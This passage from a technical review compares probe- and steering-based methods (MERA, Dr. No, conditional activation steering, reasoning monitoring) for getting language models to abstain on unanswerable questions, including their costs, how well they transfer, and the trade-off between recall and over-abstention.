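A developer could use the same design for abstention by replacing the error probe with one for answerability and pushing the model to decline the questions the probe flags. That would not improve the probe's ranking of questions, but it could make the model's replies reflect that ranking. The probe would need to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions well, and the push would have to affect the reply as well as the probe's prediction. Lavi and colleagues' direction met both requirements to some extent, since it classified questions well and caused abstention, but they didn't try varying its strength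 by question.

Hedström and colleagues report that MERA corrects errors without lowering performance and does better than existing baselines. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) notes that MERA mainly suits tasks with labeled answers and does not directly address open-ended text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* compares MERA with its own method on reducing toxic language and finds mostly worse trade-offs for MERA. This is not an independent test, because the paper proposes the competing method.

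### Signals, costs and new kinds of question

The methods differ in when they take a reading and in how much labeled data and computation they need.

| Method | Signal | What it needs | Test on new kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional activation steering | Similarity to a condition vector | Contrasting prompts and a short search for settings | Not on unanswerable questions |
| Dr. No | Sparse features at the end of the prompt | A sparse autoencoder and labeled questions; about 1% more time | Better on some mismatches; weak on missing options and MuSiQue |
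| Wagner's choice of prompt | Probe at the end of the prompt | Labeled questions and a second prompt | CREPE only |
| Wagner's two thresholds | Probe and confidence in the answer | Labeled questions for tuning and certification; an answer to score | Certificate covers one source of questions |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Probe averaged over the reasoning so far | 2,000 labeled pairs of problems; repeated readings | From SUM to UMWP, both mathematics |
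| MERA | Predicted error | Labeled errors | Not on unanswerable questions |

The added computation is mostly small. A linear probe adds one dot product each time it is read. A policy that needs the answer's probability must first generate an answer, which it may then discard. Monitoring can also reduce computation. R1-Distill-Llama-8B used about 2,400 tokens on an unanswerable SUM problem with the intervention and 5,100 without it, because it generated less text on attempts that could not succeed. Semantic entropy takes more computation because it needs five sampled answers to each question.

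The larger difficulty is getting labeled data for the right kind of question. The reasoning probe transferred well from SUM to UMWP, where its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.97 without further training, but the two sets are similar in that their problems often lack a necessary condition. Wagner's SelfAware probes lost most of their apparent accuracy on natural questions with false premises.

A signal that transfers to another dataset may still need a new threshold. The direction and threshold that Lavi and colleagues took from SQuAD 2.0 flagged most of MuSiQue's questions, answerable or not. Used as the gate in the worked example, they would give 96 percent recall and 82 percent over-abstention, much like steering every question. Keeping the direction but choosing the threshold again on MuSiQue would lower these rates to 86 and 27 percent.
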